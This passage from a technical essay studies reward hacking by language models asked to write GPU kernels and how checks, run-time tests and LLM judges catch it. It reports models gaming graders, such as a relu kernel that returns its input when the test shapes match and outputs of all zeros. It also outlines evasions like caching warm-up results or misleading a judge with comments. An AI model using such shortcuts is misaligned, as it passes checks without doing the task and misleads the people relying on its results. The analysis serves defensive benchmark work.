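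This is feasible for a small model. AutoTriton's reinforcement learning took about 32 hours on 16 GPUs, or 512 GPU-hours. At that rate, three runs for each of the five conditions would take about 7,700 GPU-hours.

If a stricter check lowers the share of full delegation and raises the share of correct kernels, it works as intended. If delegation falls but only honest failures increase, the check keeps the model from learning to delegate but doesn't teach it to write kernels, and easier tasks or better examples would probably help. If the checker rejects fewer answers as training goes on but human readers find as much delegation as before, the model has learned to get past the checker.

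## What can a syntax check not detect?

Some hacks can be detected only by running the program on particular inputs or by observing what it does to the grader. Better rules for the source code can catch more of them. A theorem from the 1950s rules out a perfect checker for programs in general, although this limit matters less for GPU kernels than it may seem.

### Rice's theorem and short kernels

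In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property. Returning relu(xW + b) for every x is such a property, so no checker can correctly judge every possible submission.

A submission could run any program P, ignore the result, and then compute relu(xW + b) correctly. It returns the right output if P eventually stops, and returns nothing if P runs forever. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A checker that always gives a verdict must accept some bad programs or reject some good ones. Its designers can choose which error to risk, and a strict whitelist accepts fewer hacks but rejects some genuine kernels.

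The theorem is much less relevant to a short kernel with fixed input shapes. It covers programs with unlimited memory and running time, whereas a grader stops a submission after a time limit. The number of possible inputs is also finite. In our task, x has 1024 × 4096 numbers of 32 bits each, so it can take at most 2^134,217,728 values. A grader could try them all in principle, but not in practice, because that number has about 40 million digits.

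A checker could instead prove that a kernel is correct, at least if the kernel uses simple arithmetic and loops of known length. Woo and colleagues list formal guarantees among the next steps for their verifier. Rounding complicates such proofs because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. It is also hard to choose the right tolerance. *KernelBench-Verified* estimates that rounding alone can produce errors of up to about 0.0006. Tightening its tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowered GPT-5.5's share of solved Level 1 tasks from 99% to 83%, mainly by excluding kernels that add up many numbers.

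Even a proof of equivalence wouldn't expose delegation, because submission B computes the right function. A program that returns only zeros can also be correct. In one KernelBench task, the reference reduces each row to its maximum and then subtracts the mean of that single number, which always leaves zero. *KernelBench-Verified* identifies three tasks whose output is always zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros on all three, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. No input can make those answers wrong, so the benchmark excludes the tasks.

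### A relu that returns its input

Another GPT-5.5 submission was wrong for most possible inputs and still passed KernelBench's output test. The task was to apply relu to a 4,096 by 393,216 matrix. The task's `get_inputs` function, which is included in the model's prompt, draws every number between 0 and 1. Relu only changes negative numbers, so the correct output for these inputs is identical to the input.

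The submission contained a valid CUDA kernel for relu. Its `forward` method returned the input unchanged if the dimensions matched those of the test, and launched the kernel otherwise. *KernelBench-Verified* reports a speedup of 374, the highest in the benchmark. The reference has to read and write 1.6 billion numbers, about 13 gigabytes of memory traffic, whereas the submission only returns an existing array.

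An existence check would accept this program because its CUDA source contains a real kernel, and a reachability check would accept it because `forward` calls the kernel in one of its branches. The program resembles D, whose launch sits in a branch that never runs, but this program's other branch contains no PyTorch computation, so ATRL's whitelist would not reject it.

Checking a record of launches would reject the program because no kernel starts. The model could evade this check by launching its kernel on a single number and then returning the input, which takes almost no time. The replacement test would reject this version because the output stays correct without the kernel. Both run-time checks detect an idle kernel, but neither tests whether the program handles negative numbers.

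To test that, the grader only has to change the input values. *KernelBench-Verified* runs each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. When the inputs are multiplied by −1, relu should return zeros, but the submission returns the negative numbers. Drawing more inputs from the original range would never expose this. Nor would changing the shape, because the program would then launch its real kernel and return the right answer.

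*KernelBench-Verified* keeps the shapes fixed for another reason: fast kernels legitimately depend on them. If a kernel always processes 64 channels, the compiler can unroll the loop over those channels and keep the intermediate values in fast registers. A test with 128 channels would penalize this sensible optimization.

For 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed on the original inputs and failed on the changed ones. Not all of these kernels were hacks. In one case, GPT-5.5's kernel did the required work, but it calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. This well-known formula loses accuracy when the two terms are almost equal, so it suited only the original inputs.

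### Hacks on the timer and the grader

Other hacks work whatever numbers the inputs contain. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three groups taken from *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares real-world GPU kernels with hardware limits.

| Group | How the program gains | Why the source code may not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | It moves work to a background thread, another process or a separate GPU stream, outside the timed region | Legitimate programs use threads and streams too |
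| State and caching | It returns stored results, delays the computation, or behaves correctly only when it detects a check | Programs also store harmless data, such as prepared weights |
| Environment | It replaces timing or comparison functions, or lowers numerical precision for speed | It can reach those functions indirectly, and lower precision is sometimes acceptable |

Static rules can catch simple versions of these hacks, such as a direct assignment to a timing function. But a hack from any of the groups may contain a real kernel that does the whole computation. For example, a program might run its kernel during the warm-up, store the output, and return the stored copy in each of the 100 timed runs. The kernel exists, the program calls it, and it does the work, but only once. *SOL-ExecBench* counters such programs by copying the inputs and controlling where they are in memory, so that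 a program can't recognize an input by its address.

Huang and colleagues respond by testing each kernel inside the software that would use it. Their benchmark has 31 tasks, based on code changes that developers merged into PyTorch and into vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models. The new kernel replaces the original in the framework. The grader then runs unit tests, measures a language model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, and times its responses.

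A separate process does the timing, so the kernel can't tamper with the clock. If the kernel moves work to another stream, the response either waits for that work or comes out wrong. Stored results would soon cause errors, because the model calls the kernel thousands of times with changing data. The relu hack would probably fail too, since real networks pass negative numbers to relu. Huang and colleagues argue this from the benchmark's design and don't describe an experiment that tested it with planted hacks.

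The framework also exposes honest mistakes that isolated tests miss. On average, the five model configurations tested passed all unit tests on 43% of tasks, but succeeded on only 19% once the kernel also had to preserve accuracy and speed. One kernel's rounding differences were too small to fail any unit test, but over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens they lowered the language model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

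Such a test has drawbacks as a training reward. Running a whole language model for every sampled kernel takes a lot of compute, and one kernel may have little effect on the total time. The benchmark accepts a response speed of at least 0.98 times the original, so a kernel that accounts for 1% of the response time could take three times as long and still pass. The framework also doesn't check who wrote the kernel, so a library call of equal speed would pass. The test seems better suited to finished kernels than to scoring every answer during training.

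### LLM judges

An LLM judge can assess the purpose of the code as well as its form. Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 and call it only after the reachability analysis succeeds, which avoids calls for files that contain no kernel or never refer to one. The prompt describes the known kinds of hack and includes a label for unknown ones, so the judge can flag a hack that nobody has written a rule for.

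Woo and colleagues' prompt for Qwen3-235B-Instruct forbids a kernel that only adds zero or multiplies by one. This covers the version of E that escapes ATRL's placeholder rule by storing `v + 0`. The prompt also forbids leaving out a necessary step, such as computing the variance in layer normalization.

Measured error rates for such judges on kernels are hard to find. The closest evidence is an audit in *KernelBench-Verified*, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 separately judged 453 kernels that had passed on all four versions of the inputs and were faster than PyTorch.

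| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 6 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Only Claude flagged it | 8 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

At least one judge flagged 48 kernels, but both flagged only 6. A manual review classed four of the six as hacks and two as legitimate adaptations to the task's shapes. The audit can't measure how many hacks both judges missed, because that would require human verdicts on the other 405 kernels.

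Requiring agreement also discards useful warnings. According to the paper, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged used incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the tolerance. Those kernels are wrong even if they were not attempts to cheat.

In one of the four confirmed cases, both judges noticed a wrong index that the grader missed. The task was to multiply a large matrix of predictions by a list of targets and return a single average, the hinge loss. Kimi K2.6's kernel used the target for each row where it should have used the target for each column. The inputs were random and the average covered about a billion numbers, so the right and wrong results were almost equal. The kernel passed on all four versions of the inputs, with a speedup of 8.3. The error may have been an ordinary bug, but the grader would still have rewarded the kernel.

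Another confirmed case is more doubtful. GPT-5.5's kernel for cumulative products filled the output with zeros, then multiplied along each row and stopped once the running product reached exactly zero. Claude's objection that this would give wrong results for numbers of 1 or more is mistaken, because the loop stops only at zero, and every later product of ordinary numbers is then zero too. GPT-5.5's narrower objection, as a judge, was that an infinity or an undefined value later in the row would change PyTorch's result. The kernel is correct for ordinary numbers, but its 4.3x speedup comes from test inputs whose products reach zero after about 150 of 32,768 steps. Whether it is a hack depends on whether such a shortcut counts as a legitimate optimization.

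Judges have done better on some other kinds of code. On the unambiguous programming-contest problems in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, a GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known hack. The paper warns that contest problems are probably much easier to judge than larger programs with more complex goals.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives less reason for confidence. Two judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but on a set of 25 deliberately difficult cases, each matched the human label in only 19. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, and the human label differed from theirs in 5 of the 23. The set wasn't a random sample, so these figures don't give a general error rate, but they show that two judges can make the same mistake.

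A judge also reads the comments, which a syntax check ignores. A model could learn to mislead the judge by describing a PyTorch call as a safety fallback, or a copy as a necessary layout change. To remove this influence, the grader could regenerate the program from its syntax tree without comments or docstrings, as Makora already does before looking up stored grades, but misleading function names would remain.

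### Training against a fixed check

A check that works well in a benchmark may work less well in training, because training reinforces any hack that the check misses.

If a judge misses a certain hack 5% of the time and all sixteen answers in a GRPO group use that hack, there is a 56% chance that at least one passes, assuming the misses are independent. If exactly one passes and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, its advantage is +3.87. On a task where honest attempts succeed only 2% of the time, the hack earns more on average than an honest attempt. A 5% miss rate may therefore be acceptable for a benchmark but too high for training on hard tasks.

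A syntax rule always returns the same result for the same tree, so a hack that the rule covers never gets through. But if the model finds a form that passes, such as `v + 0`, it can use that form every time without risk.

The clearest example is iCoder-27B's pilot, where the model learned to satisfy the rule without writing a useful kernel. *Dr. Kernel* found a similar pattern in AutoTriton's answers, which included kernels that were never called, although poor training examples may be part of the cause.

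Developers can update the rules between training runs, as iCoder-27B's developers did. A person or another model has to read accepted answers to find the new hack. Makora's label for unknown hacks could help them choose which programs to read first. The updated rules stay fixed during the next run, so the search for new hacks has to continue.

Developers can also keep a check out of training and use it only for measurement. For example, they might reward programs that pass the syntax check and run the replacement test on only a sample of those programs, to see whether the model has learned to exploit the syntax check. Woo and colleagues' strict scoring of AutoTriton worked this way.

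Training still rewards any hack that only the reserved check detects. The reserved check also loses its independence if developers repeatedly choose the training run that scores best on it, because this selects for programs that pass it.

Another option is to hide the test inputs from the model. When *KernelBench-Verified* removed the inputs and configuration from the prompt and generated new answers, none of the four confirmed hacks remained exploitable. But this also hides the shapes, which legitimate kernels need to perform well. The prompt could give the shapes but conceal how the grader chooses the numbers. During training, the model might still infer the range of the numbers from its rewards, so the grader would have to vary that range.

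*KernelBench-Verified* acknowledges that a model could anticipate its four fixed versions of the inputs, particularly if it learns which version it failed and can try again. The paper suggests having a language model read each kernel and write inputs aimed at its weak points, such as negative numbers for a kernel that assumes positive ones. A judge that suspects a kernel is wrong would then have to supply a valid input on which the output differs from the reference, so a mistaken suspicion would lead to an extra run but wouldn't deny a genuine kernel its reward. Such a judge couldn't replace the checks for delegation, though, because B to F return the right output on every input in the task.
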